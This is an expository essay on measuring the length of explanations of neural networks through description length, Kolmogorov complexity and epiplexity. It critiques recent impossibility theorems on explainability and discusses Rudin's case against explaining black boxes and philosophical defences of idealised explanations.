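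Reasonable choices about how to count bits can change which account is shorter. Gauderis and colleagues work through a small classifier that turns 64 input features into scores for two animals and two colours. They draw it as boxes that perform computations, joined by wires. The plainest version has one box with 256 weights. An entangled version passes half of the inputs through a bottleneck that both the animal scores and the colour scores depend on. A refined version cuts the connection from the bottleneck to the colour scores, so that each colour score depends only on its own inputs. They count 8 bits per weight and 16 bits per box or wire. The last column of the table instead uses 80 bits per box or wire, the length of a ten-character label.

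| Version | Boxes and wires | Weights | Bits, at 16 per box or wire | Bits, at 80 per box or wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 | 2,288 |
| Entangled | 10 | 208 | 1,824 | 2,464 |
| Refined | 9 | 200 | 1,744 | 2,320 |

Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits assigned to each part matters less than which version is shorter. This is true for the entangled and refined versions, because the refined one has fewer boxes, wires and weights. But the single box is the longest version under their bit assignments and the shortest at 80 bits per label.

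### Codes as prior beliefs

Encoding an account in L bits amounts to giving it a probability of 2^−L, so choosing a language means assuming, before seeing any evidence, that some accounts are more likely than others. The rigged language gives one particular random table a probability of one half. Python gives a fairly high probability to anything people can state with addition and remainders, because its designers expected programmers to need those operations.

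The length of an explanation also depends on what the reader already knows. Finzi and colleagues define conditional complexity, K(x|y), as the length of the shortest program that produces x when y is available as an input. If y is the reader's background knowledge, K(x|y) measures how much the reader still has to be told. A reader who knows the trigonometric identities for the sine and cosine of a sum needs a shorter message about the adding network than one who doesn't. The background knowledge can't include x itself, because K(x|x) is close to zero for any x. An interpreter who reports a length therefore has to say what the reader is assumed to know.

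The network's own architecture can also serve as a language. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses a code in which the sender and receiver both know the architecture, and behaviours that many different settings of the weights produce get short strings. A behaviour is simple in this language if the weights don't have to be precise to produce it. Such behaviours may not be simple for people. The adding network learned to add by combining positions on circles, which few people would think of doing.

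### Adding the reader's share

Gauderis and colleagues try to count both what is in the network and how far it is from what the reader knows. Their compositional description length of a model M with an interpretation I is

L(M, I) = L_rep(M) + L_int(M, I)

Representation complexity, L_rep, is the number of bits needed for the diagram of how the parts connect, plus the bits needed to specify what each part computes. Interpretation complexity, L_int, is the number of bits needed to connect those parts to ideas the reader has. Their sum is an upper limit on the length of the explanation, because anyone with all this information can work out the explanation. The explanation must also be detailed enough to rebuild each part within some tolerance. Otherwise an interpreter could describe every part as "a mathematical function" and always be right.

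Gauderis and colleagues derive a rule from the formula that they call the parsimony criterion. If someone reorganises a network into parts that take fewer bits to describe, without changing what the network does, the explanation gets shorter only if the saving in L_rep is at least as large as any increase in L_int. By their count, going from the entangled classifier to the refined one saves 80 bits. That is ten characters of text, so two more words of explanation would probably cancel the saving. They say that separating colour from animal doesn't raise L_int, which is plausible, but they don't measure it.

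In general they can't, because they regard L_int as subjective and dependent on the reader, so they concentrate on L_rep, which a computer can minimise. They acknowledge that this could make the explanation harder to understand. For example, a reorganisation might lower L_rep by replacing parts that correspond directly to familiar concepts with parts that relate to them in a complicated, nonlinear way.

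They expect the two costs to fall together because of a conjecture they take from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the weak principle of explanatory optimism. Roughly, the conjecture is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system, so long as the system's knowledge is within some limit of complexity. The intuition is that a network does well on a task by exploiting regularities, and people often have concepts for those regularities. If so, compression that keeps only the important behaviour should leave things that people can understand.

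Gauderis and colleagues propose building this belief into the code by giving short strings to the kinds of structure that people tend to find easy, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They prove that if the code orders structures exactly as interpretation complexity does, every compression satisfies the parsimony criterion. The proof doesn't add much, because if L_int never rises when L_rep falls, it can't cancel the saving. Finding such a code is still difficult, and they say the one in their classifier example doesn't qualify.

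They are right that the theorem doesn't assume the conjecture. But without the conjecture, there is no reason to expect that minimising L_rep with any code we can write down will help people understand the network. They add that a failure to compress the parts under a suitable code indicates that the parts have no simpler interpretation, but it could also mean that the search was poor. The adding network is mixed evidence for the conjecture. People can understand its procedure, but they don't add that way themselves, and finding it took researchers a lot of work.

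L_rep also involves a trade-off, because splitting a part into smaller parts makes each one simpler but adds wires to the diagram. Gauderis and colleagues cite a result by Danhofer and colleagues that any function a computer can compute efficiently splits into pieces that each depend on only a few variables, with the number of pieces growing no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. The number of wires therefore need not grow exponentially, but a polynomial can still be large. If the number of pieces is the square of the number of inputs, a diagram with 10,000 inputs has 100 million pieces, which is too many for anyone to read.

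### Readers with limited time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. A very short program can factor any number by trying every possible divisor, but for a 600-digit number it would never finish in practice. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a system that learned to play board games at a superhuman level using only the rules and games against itself. The rules and the training algorithm are both short, so a short program could regenerate the trained network by running the training again. By this measure, the network therefore contains very little information. Finzi and colleagues reject that conclusion, and rerunning the training wouldn't help someone who wants to know how the network plays.

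Their alternative, epiplexity, sets a time limit. Consider only programs that can compute the probability of any outcome, and generate outcomes, within T steps. For data X, let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)]

which is the two-part code again, with |P| for the program's length in bits and E for an average over the data. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*, and the rest is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to measure the structure that an observer with T steps can find, while the entropy is whatever looks random to that observer. Allowing more steps never makes the best total longer.

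Pseudorandom generators show how the shortest description an observer can find depends on the observer's computing time. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random key into a long string that no reasonably fast program can tell apart from coin tosses. Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit key into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every key, find the right one, and describe the string with the generator and 128 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size), the string's entropy is almost its full length and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. The result applies to generators that meet the strict definition, which cryptographers believe exist but haven't proved to exist.

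The time limit can also make a longer account better. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, which produce recognisable objects that move and interact. An observer with unlimited time needs only the rules, because she can run them. Finzi and colleagues argue that an observer with limited time would do better to learn the objects and how they behave, even though that takes more bits than the rules. Similarly, an account of a neural network that names intermediate objects may be longer than another that is just as accurate, but a reader can use it to make predictions without simulating every lower-level step.

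Gauderis and colleagues suggest epiplexity as future work, since ordinary complexity measures assume unlimited computing power and so describe people poorly. This would only partly solve the problem, because T counts a machine's steps, and people may still be unable to follow an account that a computer can run in a second. Finzi and colleagues also can't search over all programs, so they estimate epiplexity with neural networks. The "program" whose length they report is itself a trained network that somebody would have to explain.

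### How many bits there are to explain

If an account of a network can take any form, nobody can prove that a particular large network has no exact account of, say, 10,000 bits. This follows from a theorem of Chaitin's, which Finzi and colleagues describe. For any given system of mathematical proof, there is a constant L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above L. Nearly all long strings have a complexity above L, which is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. Researchers therefore estimate lengths in restricted codes, or look for upper limits on the shortest possible length.

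The prequential code gives one upper limit on the information needed to specify the trained weights. Alice sends Bob only labels, but he ends up with the weights, so her message must contain that information. For the adding network, if Bob already has the untrained network, the training procedure and the 3,830 training pairs without their answers, he can reconstruct all 7.3 million bits of weights from the 26,000 bits of answers.

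Yang and colleagues make this more precise with the regret, the number of extra bits that the prequential code uses compared with the fully trained network. They prove that, averaged over possible data sets, the regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. If a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the regret is nearly the full length of the prequential code. Blier and Ollivier needed 45,300 bits for the labels of 50,000 photographs. Applied to their result, the theorem would put the average description length of the weights at no more than about that many bits, while the weight file of such a network takes more than 428 million bits.

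The code behind this small number gives short strings to weights that the training procedure would often produce from the same inputs with other plausible labels. Alice and Bob both need the procedure, the starting weights and the inputs, and none of these count towards the length. The theorem also requires the trained network to give its training labels at least as much probability as they have among all the sets of labels that could have led to the same weights. Nobody can check this condition directly, but Yang and colleagues expect it to fail if the network fits poorly, or if it memorises so thoroughly that its weights practically reveal the labels. Three of the 99 networks they trained on one image collection had a negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on a length, and all three had fitted their training data badly. The correlation they found between the regret and the gap in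 performance supports the regret as a measure of complexity but doesn't test whether it is an upper limit on the length of the code for the weights.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract something different. They want to know whether fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, teaches a model something new or brings out an ability it already had. Their measure is

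EDL = MDL − n × L_test

where MDL is the length of Alice's message, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the trained model's average cost per label on new data. They read the result as the number of bits of generalisable information that training has put into the weights.

The two measures give different results for memorisation. Suppose the adding network's 3,830 training answers were random and the network memorised them all. The regret would be about 26,000 bits, since the trained network can reproduce labels that each take Alice 6.82 bits to encode. The excess description length would be about zero or lower, because the network would do no better than guessing on new pairs. Excess description length is the better measure of what the network learned about the world. But an explanation of the network's function has to account for 3,830 arbitrary answers, and the regret is closer to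 the size of that task. Donoway and colleagues note that their measure concerns predictive compression under a particular training algorithm, not semantic information or the information in a model's representations.

Urdshals and colleagues start from the trained weights and ask how precisely a sender would have to specify them. If many nearby settings give almost the same loss (the average penalty that training reduces), a rough specification is enough. Let ε be the increase in loss that the sender and receiver will accept. The volume of acceptable settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller, so the cost of picking out one of them grows by about

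λ × log2(1/ε)

bits. The number λ is the learning coefficient, which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different parameter settings can give the same behaviour.

If a model has two weights and its loss is shaped like a bowl, with its lowest point at one setting of the weights, halving ε halves the area of acceptable settings. Specifying an acceptable setting then takes one more bit, so λ is 1. If the loss is shaped like a trough, so that one of the weights makes no difference, halving ε adds only half a bit and λ is 1/2. In a bowl with d weights, λ is d/2. Neural networks have many directions in which changing the weights makes little difference to the loss, so λ can be much smaller than d/2. For n training examples, Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a two-part code in which the length of the model's description grows as λ × log n. Specifying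 the weights more finely than this would add more bits to the model's description than it would save on the data.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection with compression on Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, whose developers saved copies throughout training. For each saved copy, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer allowed values until the loss had risen by 0.5. If the loss is in natural logarithms, this typically cuts the probability of the right next word-piece by about 40%. The number of allowed values needed to stay within that limit rose linearly with the estimated λ over much of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). They left some saved copies out of the fit. Other loss limits gave similar curves.

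The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimated λ and the number of values both increased during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will correlate. The estimates of λ are also implausibly low. They are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, which Urdshals and colleagues list among the serious problems with current practice. With λ at 500 and a billion training examples, the leading term of their formula would give about 15,000 bits, less than two kilobytes, for an entire language model. The estimates also change with the settings of the sampling method, so Urdshals and colleagues keep the settings fixed and compare copies of the same model at different points in training.

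## What theorems say a shorter account must lose

An interpreter can nearly always shorten an account of a network by letting it be wrong about some inputs. Several recent papers claim to prove limits on this trade-off, and some draw conclusions about what regulators can ask of AI developers. Some of the proofs fail, and the rest establish less than the papers suggest.

### Average and worst-case error

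Call the network's input-output function f, and let g be the function that someone would compute by following the account. For each input x, d(f(x), g(x)) is the distance between the two answers. When answers either match or don't, d is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. When they are numbers, such as logits, d can be the size of the difference. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses two measures of error:

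- The average error is the mean of d(f(x), g(x)) over inputs drawn from the input distribution.
- The worst-case error is the largest value of d(f(x), g(x)) for any input.

The average error can't exceed the worst-case error, so a limit on the worst case also limits the average, but not the other way round. The description of the adding network that fails only when the first number is 0 always has a worst-case error of 1, but its average error depends on how often users enter such pairs. When answers either match or don't, the worst-case error is the same for an account with one mistake as for one that is always wrong. It is more useful for numerical outputs, where it can show, for example, that an account of the logits is never off by more than 0.1.

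### A rule with exceptions

Suppose a network answers yes or no to each of 1,000,000 equally common inputs, and a 500-bit rule gives the same answer 99% of the time. The rule is wrong on 10,000 inputs. If those exceptions follow no pattern, the only way to correct the rule is to list them and reverse its answer for each one.

Naming one input takes log2(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, so naming 10,000 of them one after another takes about 199,000 bits. But the order of the list doesn't matter, and an efficient code doesn't spend bits on it. Alice only has to tell Bob which set of 10,000 inputs she means, out of all the sets of that size, and this takes about

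1,000,000 × H(0.01) ≈ 80,800 bits

where H is the function that gave the cost of the noisy dots in Dennett's frames. Together with the rule, that makes 81,300 bits. Alice can also list only some of the exceptions.

| What Alice sends | Length in bits | Average error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 500 | 1% | 1 |
| Rule and half the exceptions | about 45,900 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Rule and 90% of the exceptions | about 74,600 | 0.1% | 1 |
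| Rule and all the exceptions | about 81,300 | 0 | 0 |
| All the answers | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

Alice could reach the error rates of the two partial lists with fewer bits. If any 5,000 mistakes are acceptable, she can choose the ones that make her message shortest, and in theory she then needs only about 35,900 bits for 0.5% error. But the choice is still basically between 500 bits with 1% error and about 81,300 bits with none. The short account is over 160 times shorter than the exact one, and whether its 1% error matters depends on what it is used for.

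### The complexity gap theorem

Rao generalises this trade to any function. An explanation, in Rao's definition, is a function g that approximates f and that people can interpret, and its complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity K(g). People can interpret g, on this view, if K(g) is at most some threshold k. For a network's function f, Rao then defines

ε_f(k) = the smallest error of any g with K(g) ≤ k

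κ_f(δ) = the smallest k for which some g with K(g) ≤ k has an error of at most δ

The error function ε_f converts a length into the error that someone has to accept, and the complexity function κ_f converts an error into the length that someone has to read. If no other program does better than the ones in the example, ε_f(500) is 1% and κ_f(0) is about 81,300 bits. Rao proves that the two functions carry the same information:

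ε_f(k) ≤ δ exactly when k ≥ κ_f(δ)

By definition, an account with at most k bits and error at most δ exists exactly when κ_f(δ), the length of the shortest account with error at most δ, is no more than k. Rao applies this to regulation. If a rule requires an account to have at most k bits and error at most δ, no account can satisfy it when k is less than κ_f(δ). This is correct, but nobody can compute κ_f for a real network, so a regulator couldn't find out whether a given requirement was possible to meet.

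The complexity gap theorem states that if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then g differs from f on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption. This proof works without the constant, and it does little more than restate the definition of K(f).

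A shorter account that gives one wrong answer in a million satisfies the theorem. Rao tries to derive a stronger bound by showing that the account's worst-case error must be at least the distance from one of the network's answers to the nearest different answer. For yes/no answers that distance is 1, whether the account makes one mistake or 10,000. For real-valued outputs, a different answer can be arbitrarily close, so the bound is zero.

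Rao nevertheless uses this limit to argue that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error. The proof assumes that the unavoidable error grows as the network's complexity further exceeds what a person could understand. But the limit depends only on the distances between possible answers, not on the gap in complexity. Suppose the yes/no network had a billion inputs and the 500-bit rule was wrong on one in a thousand of them. Listing the exceptions would take 11.4 million bits, so the gap in complexity would be about 140 times as large as before, but the average error would be a tenth as large.

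Rao also proves that beyond a certain length, each extra bit reduces the error by no more than the previous one did, and treats this as a reason to choose the simplest account whose error is acceptable. The theorem is trivially true because the error is zero once the account is allowed K(f) bits, so further bits can't reduce it. At shorter lengths, the error can drop suddenly. If the million answers came from a pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit key, a short account without the key would do little better than guessing, but an account containing the generator and the key would make no mistakes.

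The complexity gap theorem compares an account's length with K(f), not with the size of the weight file, so the adding network's 160-bit formula doesn't violate it. A language model's weight file gives only an upper limit on K(f), and Chaitin's theorem implies that nobody can prove a lower limit of more than a few thousand bits. The complexity gap theorem therefore can't rule out an exact account longer than that for any particular language model.

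### Inputs that never occur

Rao claims that the average error, too, must be above zero for any account simpler than f. This is true if there are finitely many inputs and each has a positive probability, because an error on any input then raises the average. It can be false if some inputs have probability zero. Suppose the network follows the 500-bit rule exactly on half of the million inputs, and its answers on the other half, which never occur, form a random table. The rule then has an average error of zero, even though K(f) is about 500,000 bits.

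For this case, Rao replaces f with a simpler function that agrees with it on every input that occurs. Rao then claims that adding corrections for the other inputs would give a description of f shorter than K(f), which is impossible. But the corrections take at least as many bits as the simpler function saves, so there is no contradiction.

The case matters because language models have many possible inputs that nobody will ever enter. Most of the 10^47 possible inputs of ten word-pieces are gibberish. Even if each gibberish input had some tiny probability, an account that was wrong about all of them could have an average error very close to zero. Rao shows that, for a smooth function, the length of an account with a small average error depends on the variety of the inputs that occur, not on all possible inputs. If each input is a list of 1,000 numbers but the inputs that occur vary in only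 ten independent ways, the length depends on the ten rather than the 1,000.

Another of Rao's theorems about average error relies on the claim that the outputs of a short program can't carry much information. A program that copies its input is a counterexample, since it can be a few characters long and its outputs carry all the information in its inputs.

### When the error has to be large

For some functions a short account does have to be wrong often. Suppose a coin toss decided the answer to each of N yes/no questions. Rao shows that any one account, chosen before the tosses, has a probability of at most e^(−N/8) of being right about more than three quarters of them. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) accounts of k bits or less, so the probability that any of them does so well is at most

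2^(k+1) × e^(−N/8)

This is tiny as long as k is well below 0.18 × N. For a million questions, it is almost certain that every account much shorter than 180,000 bits is wrong about at least a quarter of the answers.

Rao states the result for accounts almost as long as the full table, which can't be right, because an account that lists 90% of the answers and guesses the rest takes 0.9 × N bits and is wrong only about 5% of the time. The corrected version still applies to a network that has memorised random answers. Rao suggests that complex AI systems may behave like random functions on some inputs, but the theorem doesn't show this. Networks trained on real data usually do well because the data have regularities.

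Other results concern smooth functions, whose output differs between two inputs by at most L times the distance between them. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. Rao's method describes such a function by dividing the space of inputs into small cubes and recording the output at the centre of each. Keeping the error below δ requires cutting each side of the space into at least L√d/(2δ) pieces. If L is 1 and δ is 0.1, inputs of two numbers require 8 × 8 = 64 cubes, while inputs of ten numbers require 16^10, or about a trillion.

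This calculation shows that a trillion cubes are enough, not that they are necessary, so it doesn't establish Rao's explanation of why models with many inputs are hard to explain. A function that always outputs 0.5 is smooth, and a single number describes it. That function is also a counterexample to Rao's lower limit on the error, which is meant to hold for every smooth function. Some smooth functions do need very long accounts. Suppose a function has a small bump in every cube, and a coin toss decided whether each bump goes up or down. An account precise enough to tell the two directions apart has to record every toss. So a network with many inputs could need a long account, but the number of inputs alone doesn't show that it does.

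### Four conditions that can't all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, take the network's task into account. They make four conditions measurable and argue that these can't all hold at once: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful to the AI's behaviour.

Performance is measured by the number of bits needed to encode a desired reply y to a prompt x with the model's own probabilities, −log2 Q(y|x), so a good model encodes desired replies in few bits. The complexity of the environment is the conditional complexity of the reply given the prompt, C(y|x), averaged over prompts and replies. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every possible reply to any desired precision.

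They use the length of an explanation instead of trying to define interpretability, since nobody can interpret something too long to read. By their estimate, a person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year. A language model with 7 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 28 billion bits, or about seven years of reading.

Their theorem, with lengths in bits, is

−log2 Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log2(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

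where e is a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to the prompt x, |e| is the number of characters in it, and L is the largest number of bits that any character takes. The constant c is the same for all models, prompts and replies, and in their proof it is negative, which weakens the limit.

The proof turns the explanation into a program that outputs the reply. It puts all possible replies in a fixed order and lays them end to end along the line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. Any number within a stretch identifies its reply. A reply with probability Q(y|x) needs a number with about −log2 Q(y|x) binary digits, and at most four more than that. A program containing the explanation, this number and decoding instructions can work out the reply from the prompt. This program can't be shorter than C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that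 does so. The logarithmic term covers marking where the explanation ends and the number begins, and c covers the decoding instructions and other parts of fixed length.

This is the two-part code again, with the explanation as the model and the reply as the data. If the shortest program for a reply takes 10,000 bits and the AI's probabilities encode it in 3,000, a completely faithful explanation of the AI's behaviour on that prompt needs at least about 7,000 bits, ignoring the small corrections.

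### How long an explanation the theorem requires

The inequality is correct, but it only covers explanations with no error, as Suzuki and Wang acknowledge. They conclude that people should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter. That may be good advice, but the theorem doesn't establish how much faithfulness people must give up. In the example with 10,000 exceptions, giving up complete faithfulness could mean accepting 1% error or a single wrong answer.

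One of their constructions shows that a small gain in accuracy can require a much longer account. They start with a simple probability distribution over replies and move a tiny amount of probability to one long reply that has no short description. Any exact account of the altered distribution has to be long, because someone could use it to find that reply by looking for the one whose probability went up. But the simple distribution predicts replies almost as well, and they can make the difference as small as they like. They use this to explain why they measure the complexity of individual replies instead of the whole distribution. The construction is also a reason not to read Rao's complexity gap as a measure of how wrong a short account must be.

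The explanation that the theorem can require for a single prompt is also short. A program can always output a reply by storing it in full, so C(y|x) can't be much greater than the reply's length. A reply of 1,000 word-pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most about 15,600 bits, or 15.6 per word-piece. Even if the model predicted the reply with certainty, the theorem would require an explanation of no more than about that length, which is around 2,200 plain characters and takes about two minutes to read at the speed that Suzuki and Wang use. If the model needed 2 bits for each word-piece, the maximum would fall to about 13,600 bits.

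A completely faithful explanation could be much longer, since it has to give the probability of every possible reply, but this theorem doesn't show that. For a model that always chooses the most likely word-piece, a completely faithful explanation can be as short as the reply, because a copy of the reply specifies exactly what the model does with that prompt, though it gives no reason for it. Suzuki and Wang point out that their theorem also covers internal states if these count as part of the output. Including them raises the maximum, because a network's activations usually take many more bits than its reply.

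The theorem can require a longer explanation if many prompts are treated as one input and all the replies as one output. For an adding network that has memorised 3,830 random answers and gives them with near certainty, the theorem requires less than 7 bits of explanation for one answer, but about 26,000 bits for all of them together. An explanation of a whole language model might also have to be very long to account for everything the model has memorised.

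Finding the minimum length of the explanation requires knowing how far the complexity of the desired replies exceeds the number of bits needed to encode them with the model. This difference can be zero even when the replies are complex. If a prompt has many good replies and the environment effectively picks one at random, even a perfect model can't predict which, and encoding the reply may take as many bits as its complexity. The theorem then sets no minimum length. Suzuki and Wang show that complexity can exceed the unavoidable encoding length by any amount, using an environment in which the only right reply is one fixed string with no short description. A model that always gives that reply must have the string stored somewhere, so a faithful explanation has to include it.

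They concede that their measure of complexity has "little hope of being computable in practice". They think language has high complexity by this measure, because programs wrote text badly until very large models appeared. This is reasonable evidence that good text generators need a lot of stored information, but it doesn't indicate how much of that information a useful explanation could leave out.

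### Limits on particular kinds of explanation

Other impossibility results concern explanations of a specific form, such as decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, usually to one feature at a time, and gives an answer at the end of each branch. Rao argues that for functions whose output doesn't change too quickly, the error of a tree shrinks in proportion to |T|^(−1/d), where |T| is the number of nodes in the tree and d is the number of input features. The proof has a gap, because it shows that at least one of the regions into which the tree divides the inputs must be wide, when it needs to show that none is too wide. But a tree that divides the inputs into equal cubes does achieve this rate. With ten features, halving the error at this rate takes about 1,024 times as many nodes.

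Suzuki and Wang cite Bressan and colleagues on the trade-off between a decision tree's height and how closely it can approximate a model, and Frost and colleagues on similar trade-offs for decision lists, which are sequences of if-then rules. Suzuki and Wang object that such results leave out explanations that save space by defining a procedure once and reusing it.

An account can be much shorter in one form than in another. Suppose a network takes 20 yes/no inputs and outputs yes if an odd number of them are yes. In Python, the expression `sum(x)%2` computes this in 64 bits. A decision tree that checks at most 19 of the inputs on any branch is right exactly half the time, because each unchecked input is equally likely to be yes or no. A tree that checks all 20 is always right but has 1,048,576 branches. So a proof that no small tree approximates a network doesn't rule out a short account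 in another form.

### Explanations of a single answer

Many explanation methods explain only the answer to one input, as when a bank tells an applicant why it refused a loan. Rao argues that explaining a smooth function near a single input takes very few bits, because the number grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where L limits how fast the output can change, r is the distance from the input that the explanation covers, and δ is the allowed error. This is true when r is at most δ/L, because the output then can't change by more than δ and reporting its value at that one input is enough. For larger distances, Rao divides the neighbourhood into smaller regions and has a program return the right value for each, but doesn't count the bits needed to store those values.

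The part of the result that still holds explains little. If the bank's score is 0.4 for one applicant and changes slowly as the application changes, it is about 0.4 for very similar applicants. The applicant learns almost nothing from this about how the bank decides.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) express this complaint mathematically in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. Suppose the applicant knows only that the bank's function belongs to some set, such as all decision trees. Once she learns her own score, she can rule out every function that would have given her a different one, and the explanation lets her rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative only if the remaining set is less complex than the set she had before it. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a set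 can match random labels. Ruling out some functions isn't enough, because those that remain may be just as flexible as before.

They apply the test to four popular methods.

| Method | What it reports about one input | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | how fast the output changes with each feature | differentiable functions in general | functions with small gradients and little curvature |
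| Counterfactual | a similar input that gets a different answer | differentiable functions in general | functions with a limit on how fast they change |
| SHAP | how much each feature contributes to the output, averaged over combinations of the others | decision trees in general | decision trees of small depth |
| Anchor | conditions under which the answer rarely changes | decision trees in general | decision trees of small depth |

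Gradients fail because any differentiable function can be altered within a tiny neighbourhood of the applicant's data to match the score and gradient the bank reported, without changing its behaviour anywhere else. The bank's report therefore rules out almost nothing about how its model treats other people. This is true even if the report gives the gradient to unlimited precision, so the explanation doesn't fail because it contains too few bits.

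Günther and colleagues conjecture that if a function has useful local explanations for every input, it must already be simple. They prove versions of this only for particular methods and sets of functions. According to Suzuki and Wang, Zhang and colleagues proved that explanations based on removing features can't be interpretable, consistent and efficient all at once if the functions that count as interpretable are fixed in advance.

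Günther and colleagues propose that the developer could disclose that the function is simple or changes slowly, or that the explanation could come with a guarantee that it holds throughout a region around the input. The applicant would then learn something about inputs other than her own. The results concern people who have only the prediction, the explanation and some general knowledge of the kind of function. But an interpreter who has the network's weights can run it on any input, and so can check a short account against cases its author never considered.

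## How much error an explanation can bear

The theorems leave open how wrong a short account of a network has to be, and they can't determine which mistakes are acceptable. That depends on who is using the account and what for, so a loan applicant, a bank's auditor and the engineer who trained the network may reasonably disagree about which mistakes to accept.

### Rudin's dilemma

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that nobody should rely on an explanation that is sometimes wrong when a decision can ruin someone's life. She considers explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate a black box (a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow). A perfect imitation, she argues, would equal the original, making the original unnecessary. An imitation that agrees with the black box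 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which explanations are wrong can trust neither the imitation nor the black box.

The first half of the dilemma treats models with the same outputs as equal, but one can be much shorter than another. The formula (a + b) mod 113, for example, is far shorter than the adding network's weight file. Rudin allows for such cases and says the short model should then replace the long one. That is good advice if we only want sums, but it doesn't help us find out what the network learned.

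The second half is too pessimistic about outputs. Anyone who can run the black box can compare its answer with the imitation's and find out whether a particular case is one of the 10%. This comparison can't catch an imitation that gives the right answer for the wrong reason, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. A rule that predicts someone's arrest "because they are black" could then match most of the scores while misdescribing how COMPAS calculates them. It would be behaviourally faithful, meaning that it gives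 the same outputs, but not mechanistically faithful, meaning that the parts and steps it names are those the system uses. Rudin would call such imitations summaries of predictions, not explanations.

Rudin recommends using a model that people can read instead of explaining a black box. She reports that three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. Where a readable model does as well as a black box, there is little reason to accept an imperfect explanation. But nobody has written a readable program that matches a large language model, so anyone who wants an explanation of one has to accept some error or go without.

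### Useful falsehoods

Scientists often explain things with accounts they know to be false. The ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

relates a gas's pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T through a constant R. It treats molecules as if they took up no space and never attracted one another. The van der Waals equation corrects for both and is more accurate. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 0.4% higher than the van der Waals equation does. In a half-litre container it is about 25% higher.

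The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such claims felicitous falsehoods. In *True Enough* (2017), she argues that scientists expect to replace their current models with better ones, not with the plain truth. A theory of understanding that requires truth therefore can't account for what people learn from science. Elgin asks only that people be willing to reason with the falsehoods, not that they believe them.

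Angela Potochnik argues that some falsehoods are necessary, and Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, retells one of her examples. Vampire bats must feed every night, and a bat that has fed will often regurgitate blood for one that hasn't. Biologists use a model to explain how this could evolve. In the model, pairs of bats meet repeatedly, and bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes that bats reproduce asexually and that there are infinitely many of them. Sexual reproduction and chance do affect which traits spread, but including them would make the effect of returning favours harder to see.

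Fleisher uses these cases to defend imitations of black boxes. Critics such as Babic and colleagues say that imitations provide only "ersatz understanding". As Fleisher reconstructs their argument, an imitation computes a different function from the original and doesn't match its outputs perfectly, so it probably can't provide much understanding. Fleisher accepts both premises but says the conclusion doesn't follow, because the gas law and the bat model have the same two defects.

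His main example is LIME, a method for explaining a single decision. To explain why a network labelled a photograph as a wolf, LIME makes many copies of the photograph with different patches greyed out, runs the network on each copy, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. The patches that matter most in the formula become the explanation. In one case, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, even though the classifier didn't compute a linear formula.

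Fleisher distinguishes idealisations from plain mistakes by looking for deliberate falsehoods that simplify the account, flag what makes no difference, or isolate the cause of interest. For example, setting the attraction between molecules to zero in the ideal gas law flags that the attraction hardly matters. Fleisher concedes that a plain mistake can also simplify an account, so these signs count as evidence of idealisation only if the account predicts well. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also answers Rudin by pointing out that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, and tries to separate idealisation from deception.

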